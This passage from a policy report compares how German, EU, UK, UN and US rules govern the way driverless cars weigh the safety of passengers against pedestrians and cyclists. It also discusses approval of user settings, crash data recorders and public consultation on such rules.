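National approval authorities, or the testing companies they use, check compliance. The manufacturer describes how the system plans its driving and declares it free of unreasonable risk, but the regulation does not list cost-function weights among the documents the manufacturer must submit. An authority that suspected a preference for passengers would probably have to ask for the weights, or run paired simulations in which only the people's positions changed. Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, or up to €45 million for a fleet of 1,500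 such vehicles.

Fleets of a single type could not grow much faster than that, because the EU has capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this cap for cars that park themselves. It kept the ban on weighing lives and added requirements for automated parking. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path, so the dilemma should never arise.

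The amendment also requires the manufacturer to specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Testers then place an object of that size in the car's path, for example behind a bend or at the bottom of a ramp, and check that the car stops. A similar requirement for city streets would do more for children than the ban on weighting by age, because detectors miss children far more often than cars will have to choose between two lives.

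### The United Kingdom's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, a vehicle may drive itself on public roads only if it can do so safely and legally. The transport secretary must judge this with the help of a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain to become safer because of them. British law does not ban weighing one life against another.

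That phrase is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had offered three possible standards for automated cars:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
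- safer overall than the average human driver.

Respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest, so the Commissions left the choice to the government. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

In June 2026 the UK government published a draft statement of ten safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers. The department argued that this is already higher than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also expected that a higher standard would delay the introduction of cars that might save lives. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults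 on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the full framework should follow by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026).

Comparing a self-driving car with a good driver works well for speed and following distance, but it gives little guidance in a dilemma. People rarely expect a driver with half a second to react to make the best moral choice, and courts usually make allowances for this, but the engineer who writes the car's rule has months to decide. If the car only has to do as well as a good driver in a panic, almost any rule for a dilemma would pass.

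Two of the ten principles concern fairness. Under principle 6, the car should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under principle 7, it should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and the draft mentions children, older adults and disabled people. These principles could apply to a car whose sensors often miss children, though the EU's ban probably could not, because the principles are about what happens to each group.

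The word "disproportionate" weakens principle 6, however. In the same document, the department wrote that better safety overall should not come "at the expense" of any group, but the principle would apparently allow an increase in risk that was proportionate to the benefit. In the lane-position example, a manufacturer could argue that the additional crashes with cyclists were proportionate because the car's position prevented a larger number with oncoming vehicles. Deleting the word would remove that defence, although it might also block some changes that save many lives and add very little risk for one group.

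The department rejected a numerical target because the first British fleets will be too small to provide reliable statistics. It cited Waymo's American figures, which cover 56.7 million miles and show 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A British fleet of 500 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would need nearly three years to cover the same distance. The objection is therefore sound for the first approvals, but weaker for the annual safety reports that the Act requires once the cars are in use. The government could publish the figures for each group in those reports without making them a condition of approval.

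The principles contain no rule about settings that passengers can choose. But Principle 1 requires the car to obey speed limits, so an authorised car could not have Tesla's speed offset while it was driving itself. Principle 10 affects planners that learn from recordings. Data from human drivers used to judge whether a car is safe should come from drivers who are sober, attentive, law-abiding and representative of Great Britain. A company could not justify a narrow passing distance by showing that careless drivers leave the same gap.

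The department left explainability out of the principles because it thought other rules would deal with it better. The authority can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation and fine the company responsible. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. A company that hid a selfish weighting might commit this crime if the weighting was relevant to safety and officials had asked for it.

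### The UN regulation that is not yet in force

The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved regulations for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for such systems. One of the two texts is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries that do not, such as the United States.

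Regulation 185, the text for countries with type approval, is still legally a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments until 30 January 2027 to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

Both texts depend mainly on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system and monitor its cars in use. In reports of the negotiations reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Regulation 185 sets the same general standard as Britain, that of a competent and careful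 human driver.

The session reports do not mention any rule on whose safety should come first. An authority might still ask a manufacturer to show in its safety case that pedestrians and cyclists are not worse off. If it doesn't, the manufacturer could base its case on total risk alone. According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments were due to consider a guidance document on the new rules in November, and that document would be a sensible place to include this question. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework.

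The flexible approach makes sense because a planner has to deal with millions of different situations. Fixed tests suit brakes, but a planner could pass any short list of them and still fail elsewhere. The approach is harder to apply to moral rules, because a car can be safe enough overall and still treat some people unfairly. The EU's ban on preferring passengers applies however safe the car is overall. If the EU ever replaced its own regulation with the UN's, it would have to carry that ban over deliberately.

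China took part in the talks and is writing its own national regulation. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that this regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. The session report does not record whether any of these provisions concern the choice between lives.

### The United States

In September 2016, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, published a Federal Automated Vehicles Policy that listed 15 subjects manufacturers should cover in a safety assessment, including ethical considerations. The agency wanted manufacturers to make ethical choices consciously and to develop the algorithms openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. It gave the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car can get past only by crossing a double yellow line, so making progress conflicts with obeying the law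 and possibly with safety.

A year later, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced the policy with *A Vision for Safety 2.0*. The new list had 12 subjects and no longer included ethics, privacy or registration. The practical loss was small because both documents were voluntary, but the 2016 policy had established that the choice was a matter for public discussion. NHTSA's recent work at the UN shows no sign that ethics has returned. In October 2026 the agency submitted a list of possible chapters on subjects such as safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and accessible design, and GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the list includes none on ethics.

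The House of Representatives passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017 without opposition, but the Senate's version failed after Democrats objected that it did too little about safety and liability. Congress appears to have passed no comprehensive law since. NHTSA can still order a recall if a setting creates an unreasonable risk, as Tesla's rolling stops did. But it would first have to find the setting, and then show that a setting that favors passengers is a safety defect and not just an unattractive design choice.

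States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and California uses this power more actively than most. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict, suspend or revoke it. In 2023 the department suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian and the department concluded that the company had misrepresented what happened. The department also barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after the incidents at a construction closure.

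That decision shows how quickly a regulator can act through a permit. California's restriction took effect at once, while NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's red-light violations was still running after five months. But California was reacting to plainly visible behaviour. Its permit rules do not appear to cover how a car weighs one person's safety against another's, and a bias that emerged only over millions of miles would give officials no incident to react to.

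California could probably add such a condition. Federal law stops a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard already covers, and no federal standard covers moral weights. The 2017 bill would have barred states from setting performance standards for these cars, so a future federal law could stop California from adding the condition even if that law contained no ethical rule.

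### The regimes compared

The table covers driverless vehicles only. Where a rule is silent, it gives the most likely consequence.

| Regime | Does it regulate the weighing of lives? | May users adjust the weighting? | Who can see the rule? | Does it control later changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, it bans weighting by personal characteristics | Silent, but the KBA would have to approve the setting | The KBA, which can demand the algorithms | Yes, every change needs approval before use |
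| EU | Yes, it also bans putting people outside the car second | Silent, but no setting could favour passengers in an emergency | The approval authority, from the maker's description | Partly, through UN Regulation 156 |
| United Kingdom (draft principles) | No, but it discourages a disproportionate risk to any group | Silent, but the car must obey speed limits | Left to rules still in preparation | Left to rules still in preparation |
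| UN Regulation 185 (not in force) | No such rule in the session reports | No such rule in the session reports | The approval authority, as far as the safety case covers it | Partly, through safety management and monitoring |
| United States (federal) | No | No general rule | NHTSA, if it investigates | Only afterwards, through a recall |

None of the five requires a company to tell the public how its cars weigh people's safety. The German commission had recommended that the public have a right to know the principles behind the programming and that an independent body review them. The 2021 Act instead gave the KBA access to the algorithms. This protects trade secrets, but a cyclist has to rely on the KBA to examine them.

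### Approving every setting and limiting selfishness

Formosa's proposal for compulsory defaults and limited user control would need somebody to approve both the default and the limits. An authority could go further and test the car with each driving-style setting before users could select it. German law has a rough precedent, because the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) must separately approve automated functions that a manufacturer builds into a car and switches on later.

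The main objection is the amount of testing required. Tesla's American cars have five speed profiles, so each update that affected driving could require five sets of tests instead of one. A dial like the Ethical Knob has far more positions, but an authority could test the two ends and a few positions between them, because its formula changes gradually and anyone can calculate the rest. A learned planner, however, might behave unexpectedly at an untested setting. Manufacturers would probably respond by offering fewer settings, which would please supporters of mandatory rules but not Millar.

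The EU's one-to-one rule is the simplest form of the threshold that Contissa and colleagues proposed, and a larger ratio would be hard to defend to the pedestrians it affected. Bracanović objects to the state ranking lives, and that objection would apply to any ratio. A limit on written weights also has a practical weakness, because a company could avoid it by using an end-to-end planner, which has no written weights.

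A legal minimum for behaviour would avoid this problem. Many countries already require human drivers to leave a fixed distance when they pass a cyclist, and an authority can measure that distance whatever software the car uses. Such a rule would affect every trip, whereas a limit on selfishness would matter mostly in rare emergencies. But the rule would be less flexible. A car on a narrow street might have to wait behind a cyclist for several minutes even if it could safely pass slowly and a little closer.

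### Recorders and crash investigators

Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in 2017 that robots and driverless cars should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would store what the sensors detected, what the machine decided and, if possible, why. The recorder that Bremner and colleagues built for their robot does this on a small scale.

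The law already requires some data recording. The EU's regulation requires fully automated vehicles to record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre or a collision, along with the time, the place, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store speed, acceleration and other data after crashes, near misses and unplanned swerves. The new UN rules also include data recorders, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

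None of this would necessarily show how the car weighed one person's risk against another's. An investigator would learn that the car swerved because it detected an obstacle, but not that it had rejected another path because it counted a passenger's risk more heavily. To show that, the recorder would have to store the paths the car considered and the estimated risk to each person on each path. The Munich planner already calculates these figures. An end-to-end planner may never calculate them, and another program's later explanation could sound convincing but be wrong.

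Privacy is the other objection, since a detailed record shows where people went and who was standing on the pavement. The EU has partly addressed this. When an investigator uses the car's standard interface to retrieve data from the last 30 seconds before a crash, the automated system's entries must not identify the vehicle, its user or its owner. Recording only emergencies also limits the intrusion, but it leaves out the ordinary moments when a car passes other road users, which is when most risk shifts from one person to another.

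Someone independent has to examine the crash records. The German commission suggested a public agency to collect the lessons from crashes of automated vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which followed a four-year review by the Law Commissions, provides for independent investigations, so the manufacturer and the authority that approved the car would not be the only ones to explain a crash. ETSC has pointed out that Europe as a whole has no independent body to investigate these crashes.

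Investigators who study one crash at a time can find a faulty sensor or a software error, but not an unfair lane position. For that, they would also need crash counts by type of road user and the distance driven with each software version.

### Consulting the public on the rule

Winfield called for public consultation only on explicitly ethical machines. In 2020, the European expert group recommended more broadly that the public participate in decisions about automated vehicles and that shared ethical principles govern dilemmas. It also recommended independent audits of the algorithms, so that the public would not have to rely on the manufacturer's description.

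Britain has come closest to such a consultation. Anyone could comment on the draft safety principles, and the Department for Transport had already commissioned six workshops in three places to find out what people thought of the safety standard. Participants gave it moderate support, although many found "careful and competent" ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, rarely statistics, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. But the consultation covered general principles, not how much delay or added risk a passenger should accept to give a cyclist more room.

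Questions like these would be more useful than another survey about runaway trams, because they concern the numbers that engineers have to choose. A consultation could show people two simulated drives, one slower and one with narrower gaps, along with the expected injuries to each group. The answers would still depend on who took part. Most countries have more motorists than cyclists, and motorists could vote to save themselves a few seconds even if that put cyclists at greater risk.

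Germany's ban on using personal characteristics prevents the worst unfairness a majority could impose, because cars cannot be programmed to value the old less than the young even if most people want it. The EU's ban on preferring passengers similarly protects people outside the vehicle, at least in an emergency. A consultation on how cars should weigh risks in everyday driving would need a similar limit set beforehand, such as the expert group's condition that no category of road user face greater risk than with human drivers.
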